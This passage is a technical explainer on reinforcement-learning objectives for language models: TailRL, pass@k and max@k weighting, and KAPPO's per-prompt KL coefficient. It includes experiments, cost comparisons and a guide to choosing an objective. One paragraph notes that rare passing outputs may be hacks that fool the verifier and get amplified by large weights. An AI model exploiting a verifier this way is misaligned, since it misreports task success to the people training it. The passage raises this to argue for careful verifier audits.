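MaxRL needs pass/fail rewards. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it by treating every possible threshold τ as a separate pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

∫₀¹ log P(R > τ) dτ,

the average log-probability of exceeding a randomly chosen threshold. Its gradient is the sum of all the max@k gradients, each multiplied by 1/k, and with pass/fail rewards it becomes MaxRL.

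At each threshold, the program divides one unit of credit equally among the outputs that exceed it. With the earlier rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, all four outputs share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, and the best output alone gets the credit for those between 0.5 and 0.9. Their total credits are 0.57, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.05. Subtracting the average, 0.225, gives the advantages, and only the best output's is positive.

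In the clearest test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up if the new program was correct and 0 otherwise. Before training, 74.4% of the outputs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, which is correct more than 98% of the time and earns a reward of about 1. With TailRL, the model kept trying riskier rewrites, so a smaller share of its programs were correct, but its average reward reached 2.92. The best of 1,024 samples from the TailRL model was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

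TailRL therefore did better even on expected reward, which GRPO and RLOO were trying to maximise. Those two methods got stuck copying because, once nearly all samples were copies, the model almost never produced a faster program to learn from. In a maze task, TailRL also learned when the starting model found a shortest path only once in 10,000 tries, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. When the starting model found shortest paths often, the three methods performed similarly.

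TailRL can also reduce the number of samples needed after training. On a task of clicking the right place in a screenshot, its pass@1 was about the same as RLOO's. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with eight samples, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so with four.

### Setting the regularisation for each prompt

Matrenok and colleagues show that optimising pass@k doesn't require a group of k outputs at every update. They add the usual KL penalty with coefficient β to the pass@k objective and solve for the best policy. The solution has the same form as for expected reward, but with a separate coefficient for each prompt:

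β_eff = β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1)),

where p* is the success rate of the best policy. The denominator is the pass@k weight at the optimum. It is the same for every output to a given prompt, so multiplying the reward by it has the same effect as dividing β by it. To find p*, one solves

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · log[ p*(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p*)) ],

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate. The equation always has exactly one solution if p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1. For β = 0.5:

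| Starting success rate | Best success rate, k = 1 | Best success rate, k = 4 | β_eff, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 128 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The pass@4 objective barely changes the result on the easy prompt, improves it less than expected reward does on the middle prompt, and more than triples it on the hard prompt. Across equal numbers of middle and hard prompts, average pass@1 is about 36% with k = 1 and 35% with k = 4, but average pass@4 rises from 62% to 79%.

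Before training, the method, KAPPO, samples 30 outputs per prompt from the reference policy. It uses them to estimate p_ref, solves for p*, and multiplies every reward for that prompt by k(1 − p*)^(k−1). Ordinary training then proceeds with as few as one new output per prompt. With GRPO and pass/fail rewards, the multiplier has to be applied after dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel it.

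Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the prediction. On AIME 2026 problems, training with k = 1 usually gave the best single-try accuracy (pass@1), while training with k = 2 or 4 did better when the model had many tries. The same trade-off appeared in code generation, where the reward was the share of tests passed. On the hardest MATH problems, KAPPO's pass@k was within half a percentage point of PKPO's at the k used in training, but its pass@1 was up to 2.6 points lower.

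KAPPO generated 128,000 outputs during training, 50% fewer than PKPO at k = 2 (256,000) and 75% fewer than PKPO at k = 4 (512,000). KAPPO also sampled 225,000 outputs before training. With these included, a single KAPPO run generates more outputs than PKPO at k = 2 but 31% fewer than PKPO at k = 4. The initial sampling took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for training, and later runs on the same model and prompts can reuse the samples.

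### Noise and missing signal

All these methods estimate a hard prompt's weight from very few successes. At a success rate of 1%, 30 reference outputs contain no success 74% of the time. KAPPO then estimates p* as zero and, in the example above, multiplies rewards by 4 instead of 1.7. The estimate stays fixed throughout training, so later batches don't average out the error. Sampling more reference outputs for the hardest prompts would reduce this error.

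MaxRL recomputes its weights for every batch, but on average they are still smaller than the full 1/p weight, where p is the prompt's success rate. *SERA* (2026) shows that with N outputs per prompt, the average weight is a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1) of 1/p. At a 1% success rate, this fraction is 14% with 16 outputs and 47% with 64, so *SERA* gives more of the sampling budget to hard prompts.

Large weights also magnify the verifier's mistakes. If the only passing output in a group of 16 is a lucky guess or a hack, MaxRL gives it an advantage of +15, compared with +3.9 under GRPO. False passes make up the largest share of passes on prompts where few outputs pass, so the verifier needs a more careful audit than it does when training on expected reward.

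When every sample fails a pass/fail test, no choice of weight helps. With graded rewards, TailRL can still learn from the lower thresholds if some outputs score higher than others.

### Choosing the objective

| Use of the trained model | Objective |
|---|---|
| One answer per request, or no reliable verifier | Expected reward |
| A known number of checked tries | pass@k or max@k, with k no larger than that number |
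| A varying number of checked tries | MaxRL, or TailRL for graded rewards |
| One record-breaking result | max@k with a large k, TailRL, or TTT-Discover's entropic objective |

The first row has an exception when most training prompts start with success rates near zero. MaxRL may then give better single-try accuracy (pass@1) than expected reward, because it makes more use of the few successes. A short run with each objective can show which is better, provided that pass@1 is measured separately for easy and hard prompts. An overall average can hide a loss on the easy prompts, which may be most of what users ask.
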